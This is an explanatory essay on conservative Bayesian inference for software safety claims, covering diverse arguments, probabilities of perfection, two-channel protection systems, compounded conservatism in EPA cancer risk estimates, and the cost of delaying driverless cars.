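Safety cases sometimes contain two separate arguments for the same claim, in case one is flawed. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to the saying that two heads are better than one. A British defence standard, for example, suggested combining a logical proof that a program is correct with statistical testing. If each argument alone gives 90% confidence, multiplying the two 10% doubts to claim 99% confidence can be optimistic.

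Relying on a second argument to increase confidence in a safety claim can be a serious mistake, as Littlewood and Wright (2007) showed in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In one plausible example, a second argument cut the doubt to a third, but in others, a second argument that fully supported the claim left the assessor less confident.

Littlewood and Wright's model combines testing with formal verification, which checks a program against its specification. Testers also need an oracle, a way to decide whether the program gave the right response. The specification and the oracle can both be wrong, and a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other more likely. To be cautious, they assume that every program passes verification if the specification is wrong and passes the tests if the oracle is wrong.

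A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a successful verification can lower confidence in the claim that a program's pfd is no worse than 10⁻³. Suppose the specification and the oracle are either both right, with 90% probability, or both wrong. If they are right, the program has a 20% chance of being perfect and an 80% chance of having a small flaw that gives it a pfd of 10⁻⁴. If they are wrong, its pfd is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or a dangerous 10⁻². If the specification is right, only perfect programs pass verification.

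| Possibility | At the start | After 1,000 passed tests | After verification as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and oracle right, program perfect | 18% | 19.3% | 64.3% |
| Specification and oracle right, small flaw | 72% | 69.9% | 0% |
| Specification and oracle wrong, small flaw | 5% | 5.4% | 17.9% |
| Specification and oracle wrong, program dangerous | 5% | 5.4% | 17.9% |

After the tests, the assessor is 94.6% confident in the claim, but that confidence falls to 82.1% when the program also passes verification. Most programs built to a correct specification have a small flaw and would fail verification, so a pass is a reason to suspect the specification. If the specification is wrong, so is the oracle, and the 1,000 passed tests are not evidence for the claim. Passing verification rules out programs that are flawed but acceptable, so this program is now more likely to be perfect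 but also more likely to be dangerous.

The same verification helps if the assessor starts with different beliefs. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure of the specification and oracle, and the program has passed only 100 tests. If both are correct, the program has a 60% chance of being perfect, a 20% chance of having the small flaw and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Verification then raises confidence in the claim from 91% to 99%, because most of the doubt was about dangerous programs that verification against a correct specification would catch. A second argument is useful when it can expose the errors behind the remaining doubt, but it can be harmful when the doubt lies mainly in an assumption that both arguments share.

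Littlewood and Wright do not say how often real experts would hold beliefs that produce this effect. Their full model also allows for verification mistakes when the specification is right, and an expert would need to judge its twelve parameters. But the example shows that an assessor can't assume that more supporting evidence means more confidence.

The assessor can include the shared assumptions when calculating the combined confidence, as in the table, and look for a second argument that does not depend on them. If the testers in the first example had an oracle that was right even when the specification was wrong, a dangerous program would almost certainly have failed at least one of the 1,000 tests, and the doubt remaining after both testing and verification would be about one in 100,000. But Littlewood and Wright point out that such independence has proved "extremely elusive" between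 different versions of the same program, and they expect similar difficulties with arguments.

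## How can a cautious claim be strong enough to use?

Conservative Bayesian inference reports the most pessimistic conclusion that the assessor's stated beliefs allow, which is sometimes too weak to support any decision. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call pessimism "a two-edged sword" because it prevents dangerous errors but can make a prediction useless. To get a stronger claim that is still guaranteed to be conservative, the assessor has to justify more beliefs or narrow the claim's scope, for example to safety over a shorter period.

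### Guarantees with nothing in them

In the 90% example, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of surviving the next demand to zero, however many successes the system has had. If the assessor justifies probabilities for three ranges of pfd instead of two, the guaranteed chance stays above zero but has an upper limit. Suppose the ranges are up to 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Salako and Muhammad show that after a failure, the guaranteed chance of surviving m more demands never exceeds (1 − 10⁻⁴)ᵐ, however many successes follow the failure. For 10,000 demands, this limit is 37%. It would be 90% if the assessor could end the middle range at 10⁻⁵.

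A failure-free record also has limited value, because the worst-case mean pfd never falls below the level the assessor named at the start. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider an assessor who named 10⁻³. After a billion demands without a failure, the method still gives a pfd no better than 10⁻³, although a system with that pfd would have failed about a million times. They call such a prediction neither useful nor credible.

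Salako and Muhammad argue that the zero exposes a gap in the evidence, which is logically correct. But the billion-demand case shows that the gap can also be in what the assessor wrote down. Someone who names 10⁻³ usually thinks that much lower values are possible, and a billion successes ought to make those values far more probable, but the calculation cannot use that belief unless it is stated. A regulator can therefore conclude from an empty guarantee that the stated case is too thin, but cannot treat it as an estimate of how the system will behave.

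Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, accept that assessors often hold beliefs they have not expressed. They propose that, before seeing any test results, the assessor review the priors that fit the stated beliefs and rule out the unbelievable ones, because an assessor who waited for a disappointing answer could add whichever belief would secure the licence.

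### Adding justified beliefs

Each additional belief that an assessor states rules out some priors, so the worst case can only stay the same or move closer to the ordinary Bayesian answer. Littlewood and colleagues describe a trade-off between how conservative the result is and how much work it takes to form the beliefs behind it. They suggest that, besides a confidence bound, assessors could state a limit on the mean pfd, a minimum chance of passing a given number of tests, or a probability that the system is perfect.

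A perfect system, in this sense, has no fault that could make it fail in its stated use. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who gives a program a 90% chance of being perfect, a 5% chance of a pfd above 10⁻³, and a 5% chance of something in between. After 10,000 successes, the guaranteed probability of perfection is 94.7%. Even infinitely many successes would not raise it, because a program with an extremely small pfd would produce the same record.

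They then rule out priors that they think no reasonable assessor would hold, such as those that put a lump of probability on one exact non-zero pfd. As an illustration, they also restrict the remaining priors to beta distributions with a single peak. The figure rises to 99.3%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming a beta distribution. Other smooth priors with one peak can still put 5% of their probability extremely close to zero, where no feasible test would expose it, and the answer would then stay at about 94.7%. An assessor who wants the higher figure needs a reason to believe that the prior should be a beta distribution.

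### What a chance of perfection adds

A probability of perfection removes the floor because it assigns some belief to a pfd of exactly zero. If that probability is P, the system has at least probability P of surviving any number of demands. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an ordinary reliability claim. For a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands, a system needs a pfd of about 10⁻⁴, and for 10,000 demands it needs about 10⁻⁶. A 99% probability of perfection gives at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of demands.

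Strigini and Povyakalo worked out what a clean record adds. Suppose the system has passed n demands and the assessor has stated only P, with nothing about how bad an imperfect system might be. Let u be the average chance that an imperfect system would have passed those n demands. For a system with a known pfd, the chance of passing 2n demands is the square of the chance of passing n. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so an imperfect system passes all 2n demands with probability at least u². By Bayes' theorem,

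chance of surviving n more demands ≥ [P + (1 − P)u²] / [P + (1 − P)u]

The right side equals 1 when u is 0, because the record then proves that the system is perfect. It also equals 1 when u is 1, because the imperfect system then practically never fails. The lowest value lies between these extremes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − P)u² + 2Pu − P = 0

and the positive solution is u = √P/(1 + √P). Putting this back into the fraction gives the bound:

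chance of surviving n more demands ≥ 2√P / (1 + √P)

With P at 90%, the bound is 97.4%. In the worst case, an imperfect system would have had about a 49% chance of producing the clean record. If the record is 1,000 demands long, this means a pfd of about 0.0007, which is high enough to matter even though it may produce no failures in the record.

Strigini and Povyakalo's proof also covers future periods longer or shorter than the record. The bound depends only on P and on the ratio between the two lengths.

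| Future demands, as a multiple of the clean record | P = 50% | P = 90% | P = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 1 | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| No limit | 50% | 90% | 99% |

In the 90% example, 1,000 successes guarantee at least an 88.1% chance of surviving 1,000 more. If the assessor could justify 90% confidence that the system is perfect, instead of 90% confidence that its pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, the guarantee would be 97.4%. The difference grows with the length of the record. After 10,000 successes, confidence in perfection still guarantees at least a 97.4% chance of surviving another 10,000, but the guarantee from the 10⁻⁴ bound cannot exceed 37%.

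Strigini and Povyakalo compare these figures with the far less cautious ones from a flat prior, which assumes that an imperfect system's pfd is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With that prior, the risk of failure in the second thousand demands is about 0.006%, compared with 2.6% in the worst case.

One failure invalidates the argument, because the system is then known to be imperfect and the assessor has made no claim about imperfect systems. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because when a product with a reputation for having no design faults fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the fault, and the repaired version needs a new assessment. This reasoning suits a reactor's shutdown system better than a large fleet of cars, which will have some accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

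Many systems are too complex for anyone to call them perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a pfd close enough to zero works almost as well. For example, if the 90% belief is in a pfd of at most 10⁻⁹ instead of in perfection, the guaranteed chance of surviving 10,000 demands falls by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues call such a system "quasi-perfect".

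### A claim for when the main claim is false

The remaining doubt about software can be unacceptable even when the software is very probably perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine an assessor who is 90% confident that some aircraft software has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. This satisfies a literal reading of the American requirement that such failures are "not anticipated to occur" in the life of an aircraft type. But if the software does have such a fault, it might cause a catastrophe on 1% of flights. The risk of catastrophe on the first flight would then be 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand.

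A backup claim limits the risk in that case. If the assessor can show that faulty software would fail on at most one flight in 100,000, the risk on the first flight drops to one in a million. The backup claim is far easier to support than the usual aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour because it is ten thousand times weaker, assuming a flight lasts about an hour.

Backup claims help most before a system has an operating record. If we claim only a 90% probability that an untested system is perfect, it has at least a 90% chance of surviving its first 100 demands. Adding a backup claim that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10⁻³ if it is imperfect raises this to 99%. Over 10,000 demands the backup claim adds almost nothing, because a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ would very probably fail at least once.

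### Letting early use support later use

Bishop and colleagues used Strigini and Povyakalo's bound to calculate how fast an operator can expand the use of a new system that has run safely so far. The operator chooses an acceptable chance of a mishap, such as 5%. The "confidence horizon" is then the amount of further operation for which the chance of no mishap is guaranteed to be at least 95%. If the system has a 92% probability of being perfect, the horizon is about five times the clean record, so a fleet of fixed size that has run safely for two months can run for another ten months.

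Before operation begins, there is no failure-free record to support a claim about future demands. The operator therefore needs another justification for the first stage, which a backup claim can provide. If an imperfect system would have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 10⁻³, a 92% probability of perfection guarantees at least a 95% chance of surviving the first 980 demands. If the system handles those without failure, the record supports another 4,900.

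A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and all of them stay in use, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. A horizon of k times the past distance then lasts only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the past period, or 1.45 times when k is 5. After five years of such growth, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the company then opens a second, identical factory, the horizon falls to 5.8 years. Bishop and colleagues suggest that decision-makers adjust production to keep the horizon long enough.

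Their method cannot use a short record to justify long-term confidence. To have 95% confidence in a future period as long as the record, the operator needs an 82% prior probability of perfection. For a period a hundred times as long, the operator needs a 95% prior probability, so the record adds almost nothing.

Bishop and colleagues think the method could cover the whole life of some simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in a mine. For driverless cars on public roads, they recommend it only for early operation, partly because companies change the software often. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have extended conservative Bayesian inference to changed vehicles, on the assumption that the change was an improvement.

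### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Probabilities of perfection are also useful for systems with two channels, either of which can make the plant safe. Sizewell B, for example, has a primary protection system that runs about 100,000 lines of code and a simple, hard-wired secondary one. An assessor cannot multiply the two channels' pfds to get the system's pfd, because a demand that causes one channel to fail may also be difficult for the other.

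Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a multiplication that is valid. Let p_A be the complex channel's pfd and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if channel A fails on the demand and channel B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If we know p_A and p_B, then learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand. The probability of both is therefore the product, and

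system pfd ≤ p_A × p_B

The step works because perfection is a property of channel B as a whole, whereas a failure happens on a particular demand. If B's probability of failure on demand (pfd) replaced p_B, both events would depend on the demand's difficulty.

In practice, nobody knows either number, and doubts about them can be connected. If channel A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the plant needs, channel B's developers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such shared problems and assume that the system always fails if one exists. The bound becomes

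C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's mean values for the two numbers when there is no shared problem. Their example uses 10⁻³ for P_A, 10⁻² for P_B and 10⁻⁵ for C, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A 99% probability of perfection, combined with a pfd that testers can demonstrate, thus supports a claim fifty times stronger than channel A alone.

Half of that figure comes from C, and Littlewood and Rushby took its value from a limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about shared faults. If C were 10⁻⁴, the result would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and no improvement to either channel could bring it below 10⁻⁴. A shared problem occurred in 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because fuel was not reaching their tanks, although the aircraft had plenty elsewhere. The computer controlling the fuel could not send its commands, and a separate low-fuel warning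 had no effect because the warning system discarded it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy.

Littlewood and Povyakalo developed a way to avoid choosing C. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. They call this "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The result does not limit how high the pfd could be if the doubts are justified. The stated beliefs allow a 5% probability that both bounds are wrong, and in that case the system could fail every time, so the mean pfd could still be about 0.05.

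### Where could a probability of perfection come from?

Testing a system cannot establish how likely it is to be perfect, because tests barely raise the guaranteed probability of perfection. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification is stronger evidence, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby think the probability that a simple, thoroughly analysed channel is imperfect could credibly be between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, but they admit that there is no experience in assessing such probabilities.

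One possible source is the track record of the verification methods. Suppose programs of a certain kind contain half a fault on average before verification, and experience shows that the checks catch 98% of faults. If faults occur and escape independently, about 99% of such programs will have none left. Strigini and Povyakalo note a difficulty with this reasoning, since nobody knows for certain how many faults an earlier program contained.

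Another source is the developers' earlier products. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs a development process might produce. The probability of perfection is the chance of drawing a perfect one, and earlier products are earlier draws. An assessor who states only one confidence bound on this chance learns nothing from any number of successful products, because the worst case puts all the belief next to the bound.

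The assessor learns a little with two bounds. In one example, the assessor starts with 5% doubt that the process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time, and 10% doubt that it does so at least 99% of the time. For simplicity, Zhao and colleagues assume every imperfect program has a pfd of 10⁻³.

| Earlier products | Clean demands for each | Doubt about 90% | Doubt about 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
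| None | None | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5.3% |

Longer records do not help here because 10,000 demands would already have exposed almost any imperfect product. More products would help, but few developers have built fifty similar safety systems. If imperfect programs had a pfd of only 10⁻⁶, ten products with 10,000 clean demands each would leave the first doubt at almost 5%.

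Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that the necessary evidence about development methods is not widely available. They expect the approach to be most useful at first to companies that keep good records of their own products. Until better data exist, predictions over short periods are safer than predictions over long ones. Suppose an assessor uses a 90% probability of perfection when the evidence supports only 50%. For a period a tenth as long as the clean record, the assessor would guarantee a 99.6% chance of survival when the correct figure is 97.4%. For a period ten times as long as the record, the assessor would guarantee 93% when the correct figure is 60%.

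## What happens when many cautious steps are combined?

Combining cautious steps does not produce a predictably cautious result. The product of several high estimates can be far more pessimistic than assessors intended, while multiplying the failure probabilities of two backup channels can give a result that is far too optimistic, even when each probability is cautious on its own.

### Five high estimates multiplied together

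Many risk estimates come from multiplying several factors. The cancer risk from a factory's fumes, for example, depends on how much the factory releases, how much of that reaches people, how much they breathe in, and how harmful each unit is. Assessors are unsure of every factor, so as a precaution they often set each one at its 95th percentile, which the true value has a 5% chance of exceeding.

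Suppose there are five independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution of the same spread. This means that the logarithm of each factor follows the normal bell curve. Taking logarithms also turns the product into a sum. On the log scale, each 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the factor's average, so the five together lie 5 × 1.645 = 8.22 of these standard deviations above the average total. But the standard deviation of the total is only √5, or 2.24, times that of a single factor, because high values of some factors tend to offset low values of others. The cautious product is therefore

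8.22 / 2.24 = 3.68

standard deviations above average on the total's own scale. A normal quantity goes higher than that about once in 8,500 cases. The assessor accepted a 1 in 20 chance of being too low at each step, and ended up with a 1 in 8,500 chance overall.

In the next table, the last column is based on modest uncertainty, meaning that each factor has about a two-in-three chance of being between its median divided by 1.65 and its median multiplied by 1.65.

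| Factors set at their 95th percentile | How often the true value is higher | Size of the product compared with the true 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | the same |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 1 in 460 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 1 in 8,500 | 9.7 times |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 280 times |

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, described this effect in general and nicknamed it "creeping safety". Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, measured it in five published simulations, using the same two measures as the table. The compounding was dramatic in some simulations and slight in others.

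Combining cautious steps can add only slight caution when a single factor accounts for most of the uncertainty. If the assessor is unsure of one factor by about seven times in either direction and of the other four by only 10%, the true value exceeds the product of the five cautious values in about one in 40 cases. That product is less than twice the true 95th percentile. An assessor therefore cannot tell how cautious a result is by counting the cautious steps.

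### The dispute over cancer risks

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser accused American regulators of exaggerating cancer risks by combining many cautious assumptions. Most of their examples came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To estimate the highest risk to any individual, the agency imagined someone who spends a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. To convert doses from mice to humans, it compared their surface areas instead of their weights, which made the estimated risk about 13 times higher. It also counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones.

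Each choice could seem reasonable by itself, but if a risk is the product of five factors and assessors set each at twice its mean, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times the mean risk. For the modest lognormal factors in the table, setting each at its 95th percentile would have nearly the same effect, because that percentile is almost exactly twice the mean. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts who tried just two values for each of three factors got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

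Not all regulators accepted the charge. *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter responding to the article, objected that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration used best estimates of risk rather than upper bounds.

Adam Finkel of the think tank Resources for the Future gave a more mathematical reply in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*. He agreed that multiplying five estimates, each with a 5% chance of being too low, gives a product with a much smaller chance of being too low. But uncertainty about risks often has a long upper tail, and rare high values can raise the mean a great deal. For example, in a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radioactive radon gas was about 10 picocuries per litre, although only about one home in five had more than that. An estimate that is unlikely to be too low can therefore be close to the mean, or even below it.

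Finkel's *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to the National Academies' 1994 report on risk assessment, gives a longer version of this argument. If the 95th percentile of each factor is below its mean, every further cautious step makes the product less cautious relative to the mean risk. The next table shows when this happens for five equal lognormal factors. In every row, the true value still exceeds the product only once in 8,500 cases.

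| Uncertainty in each factor, in either direction | 95th percentile of one factor, relative to its mean | Product of five 95th percentiles, relative to the mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 times | 2.0 | 33 times higher |
| 2.7 times | 3.1 | 310 times higher |
| 20 times | 1.5 | 9 times higher |
| 55 times | 0.24 | 1,200 times lower |

When the factors are equally uncertain, Finkel's reversal occurs only if each is uncertain by more than about 27 times in either direction. Few assessments have five factors as uncertain as that, so for ordinary uncertainties Nichols and Zeckhauser are right. But a single very uncertain factor can cancel the caution in all the others. If one factor is uncertain by 100 times and the other four by 1.65 times, the product of the 95th percentiles is about four-fifths of the mean risk.

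That result depends on the extreme high values of the lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit. A real factory cannot release more of a chemical than it handles, and ruling out impossible values lowers the mean. The uncertainty can still be real. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), which contains Finkel's appendix, says choosing between scientific models can change a risk estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more.

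The direct evidence was mixed. The council's report discusses two case studies that reached opposite conclusions:

- For the chemical butadiene, the EPA's estimate of the highest individual risk was about 0.1, while the study's "reasonable worst case" was about 0.0015. The council pointed out that the two figures came from incompatible models of how strongly butadiene causes cancer.
- For a coal-fired power plant, the EPA's estimate was only at the 83rd percentile of the possible risks. The 95th percentile was 2.5 times higher, and there was about a 1% chance that the estimate was too low by more than a factor of 10.

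Finkel gave another example in which the supposed excess caution was missing. The EPA had cut its estimate for the solvent methylene chloride to a ninth, but an uncertainty analysis suggested that a true 95th-percentile estimate would have been 1.5 times the old estimate. Finkel also listed risks that assessments usually left out, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from hot water in the shower. On the other side, *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argued that the EPA's own guidance on methods distorted its goal that no more than 5–10% of the people exposed to a cleaned-up waste site should face more than the target risk.

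Members of the 1994 report's committee also disagreed about when to give up a cautious assumption. Finkel wanted the EPA to keep one until knowledgeable scientists generally agreed on a replacement at the cautious end of the plausible range. The opposing appendix, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, warned that such a demanding standard would discourage research. It gave the example of formaldehyde, where the upper bound on the cancer risk at one part per million was 0.016. Measurements of how much of the gas reaches the tissues of rats lowered the bound to 0.0028, and measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.00033, so better data on one step of the assessment reduced the bound by a factor of nearly 50.

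### Uneven caution puts risks in the wrong order

If every estimate were too high by the same factor, regulators could still use the estimates to decide which risk to tackle first, but in practice the factors differ. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two substances, A and B, where A is twice as dangerous as B. If assessors overstate the risk from A by a factor of two and the risk from B by a factor of ten, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who bans B may drive people to use A instead.

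Even a uniform rule can exaggerate some risks more than others. If assessors always use results from the most sensitive species tested, a substance tested on more species will tend to look more dangerous. Finkel's example was the assumption that someone lives on the boundary of every chemical plant, always downwind. This is nearly true of some plants and far from true of others, so the estimates exaggerate the risk from some plants much more than from others.

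The EPA faced such a comparison in the mid-1980s, when it was deciding whether to tighten the limit on lead in petrol. Critics said that removing lead would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate started with results from workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million and extended them in a straight line down to a few parts per billion. The lead estimate included only harms that studies had found at or near current exposures. It showed that a tighter limit could prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease, but it covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data came from them.

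Despite this difference in treatment, the benzene risk from service stations came out at fewer than four cancer cases a year, and the EPA tightened the limit on lead. Further analysis suggested that the tighter limit would probably reduce benzene too, because leaded petrol was ruining the catalytic converters that removed benzene from exhaust. If the two risks had been closer in size, the uneven caution could have reversed the decision.

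Finkel accepted that caution could distort priorities, and proposed keeping its level roughly constant, for example by using the same percentile for every risk. This removes only some of the distortion. Suppose three lognormal risks have the same mean but are uncertain by factors of 1.65, 4.5 and 55 in either direction. Their 95th percentiles are 2.0, 3.8 and 0.24 times the mean. A regulator who ranked them by 95th percentile would give the second top priority and treat the third as trivial, although all three would do the same harm on average.

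The National Research Council suggested that the EPA could summarise a risk by the mean of its highest 5% of values, which is always above both the overall mean and the 95th percentile. For setting priorities, the Council recommended minimising the expected risk while also considering the chance of a large mistake. Finkel cautioned that no single ranking is correct when risks are uncertain, since ranking two risks by their means can give the opposite order to ranking them by their upper bounds.

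The Safety Case Forum describes over-conservatism as relatively common in nuclear safety cases too. One symptom is that a plant appears to have many shortfalls, while a valid assessment of a similar or more hazardous plant elsewhere found few or none.

### One doubt shared by two channels

Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, and the system fails only if both fail. The assessor is 99% sure that both are good, with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ each. But there is a 1% chance that a shared mistake has made both bad, with a pfd of 10⁻¹ each. Once the pfds are known, the channels fail independently. The mean pfd of each channel is

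0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻¹ ≈ 0.0011

Multiplying the two means gives a system pfd of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The correct calculation multiplies the pfds within each case first, and then averages:

0.99 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ ≈ 10⁻⁴

The product of the means is about 80 times too low because multiplying them treats the doubts about the two channels as independent, when in this example the channels are always bad together. In general, the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which is positive when the two pfds tend to be high at the same time. Here the covariance makes up nearly all of the system's pfd.

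For a single system, an assessor can safely treat the mean pfd as the true value when predicting survival. Strigini and Wright showed that, for two channels of this kind, this is guaranteed to be safe only if the system has less than about a 60% chance of surviving the period, and few critical systems are that unreliable.

The same shared doubt has the opposite effect if the system needs both channels to work. Using the means then gives a failure probability of 0.220% on the next demand, slightly above the correct 0.210%. An assessor who assumes the doubts are separate is therefore too pessimistic about this design, but too optimistic about one that needs only one working channel.

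If the assessor knows only the two channels' mean pfds, the second channel might add no safety. There could be a 0.0011 probability that both channels fail on every demand, and otherwise neither ever fails. The system's mean pfd would then be 0.0011, the same as for one channel. To claim a lower figure, the assessor needs evidence about how the doubts about the two channels are connected.

### Padding each channel and then multiplying

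Engineers know that two channels may fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Some try to allow for this by raising each channel's estimated probability of failure before multiplying the two. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes this reasoning among engineers licensing a protection system that needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁶. The engineers claimed 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other. They believed both figures were very pessimistic, so the product, 10⁻⁶, would be conservative even if the channels sometimes failed together.

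Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that this offsets optimism about one thing with pessimism about another, without measuring either. In the example of shared doubt, making each channel's mean ten times worse would have been just enough, but making it five times worse would have left the product three times too low.

Their alternative asks the assessor for a single judgement, the probability d that the channels are worse than independent. This means that the system's pfd is higher than the product of the channel pfds, p_A and p_B. If it is, the pfd can still be no higher than that of the better channel. Taking the worst value in each case, and letting p_A be the lower of the two, gives

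system pfd ≤ (1 − d) × p_A × p_B + d × p_A

With the engineers' figures and a doubt of 10%, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times their claim.

Failure-free tests of the whole system lower this bound, by the method Bishop and colleagues used for a single system in 2011. But the bound always stays above the product of the channel pfds, so no amount of testing can support a claim equal to that product while any doubt remains. To claim 10⁻⁶, the assessor must show that the channels are better than the engineers' figures. The table gives the number of failure-free demands needed when the true product is 10⁻⁷.

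| Doubt that the channels are no worse than independent | Channel pfds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | Channel pfds of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,055 | none |
| 5% | about 21,100 | none |
| 10% | 43,667 | 10,642 |

Unequal channels need less testing because the better one limits how bad the system can be. However, a pfd of 10⁻⁵ is hard to demonstrate for any channel, and the reason for having two channels is to avoid relying on a single excellent one.

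A regulator can also run the calculation backwards to find how much doubt is permitted. With pfds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ and 10,000 failure-free demands, the claim of 10⁻⁶ holds only if the doubt is at most 2.4%. Extra margin hardly changes this limit. If both channels have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the product is ten times smaller, but the permitted doubt rises only to 2.6%. Ten times more testing, or 100,000 demands, raises it to 23%. That is a lot of testing, but testing the system without any knowledge of its channels would take about 4.6 million demands.

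Littlewood and Povyakalo think the method is most useful for challenging claims in this way, because assessors have little evidence for the doubt itself. Engineers told them things like "I am 90% confident that failures of these channels will be independent". But exact independence is a single point on a range from never failing together to always failing together, and nobody has good reason to put 90% of their belief on one point. Confidence that the channels are no worse than independent is easier to defend.

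The only data Littlewood and Povyakalo found came from a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which different programmers wrote versions of the same program. A statistical test found no sign that 139 of the 162 pairs of versions were worse than independent, which suggests a doubt of 14%. The real figure may be higher, because a test can miss weak dependence and the program was much less demanding than a reactor protection system. Operators could gather better data by recording every time one channel fails and the other protects the system, but Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no industry that did so routinely.

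Their theorem assumes that the pfd of each channel is known. When a pfd is unknown, they suggest using a conservative mean as if it were the true value, which is unsafe if the same doubt applies to both channels. In the earlier example, the channels are exactly independent once their pfds are known, so the assessor could set d to zero and report 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Even with the 1% chance of bad channels entered as d, the bound is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low by a factor of eight. The assessor has to state the shared doubt separately and average over it, much as Littlewood and Rushby did when they set aside a probability for problems common to both channels.

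### When caution keeps out a safer option

Overstating a risk can cause deaths when the alternative is more dangerous. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a choice between two chemicals. The first causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. The second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. A regulator who compares upper bounds will ban the second chemical, although its average risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first.

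This mistake is especially likely with new products. In 1983, Huber warned in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that regulation could block changes that reduce risk and leave people with the hazards they already have. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that nobody knows how widely people will use a new product, which gives assessors more room for pessimistic assumptions. Meanwhile, assessors may not examine the risks of the older product it would replace.

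Nidhi Kalra and David Groves applied this argument to driverless cars in 2017, in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* reports 500 scenarios, which varied in how quickly the cars would arrive, spread and improve. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best the totals were similar, and in some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million extra deaths. Over the shorter term, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, the earlier release saved more lives in nearly all conditions.

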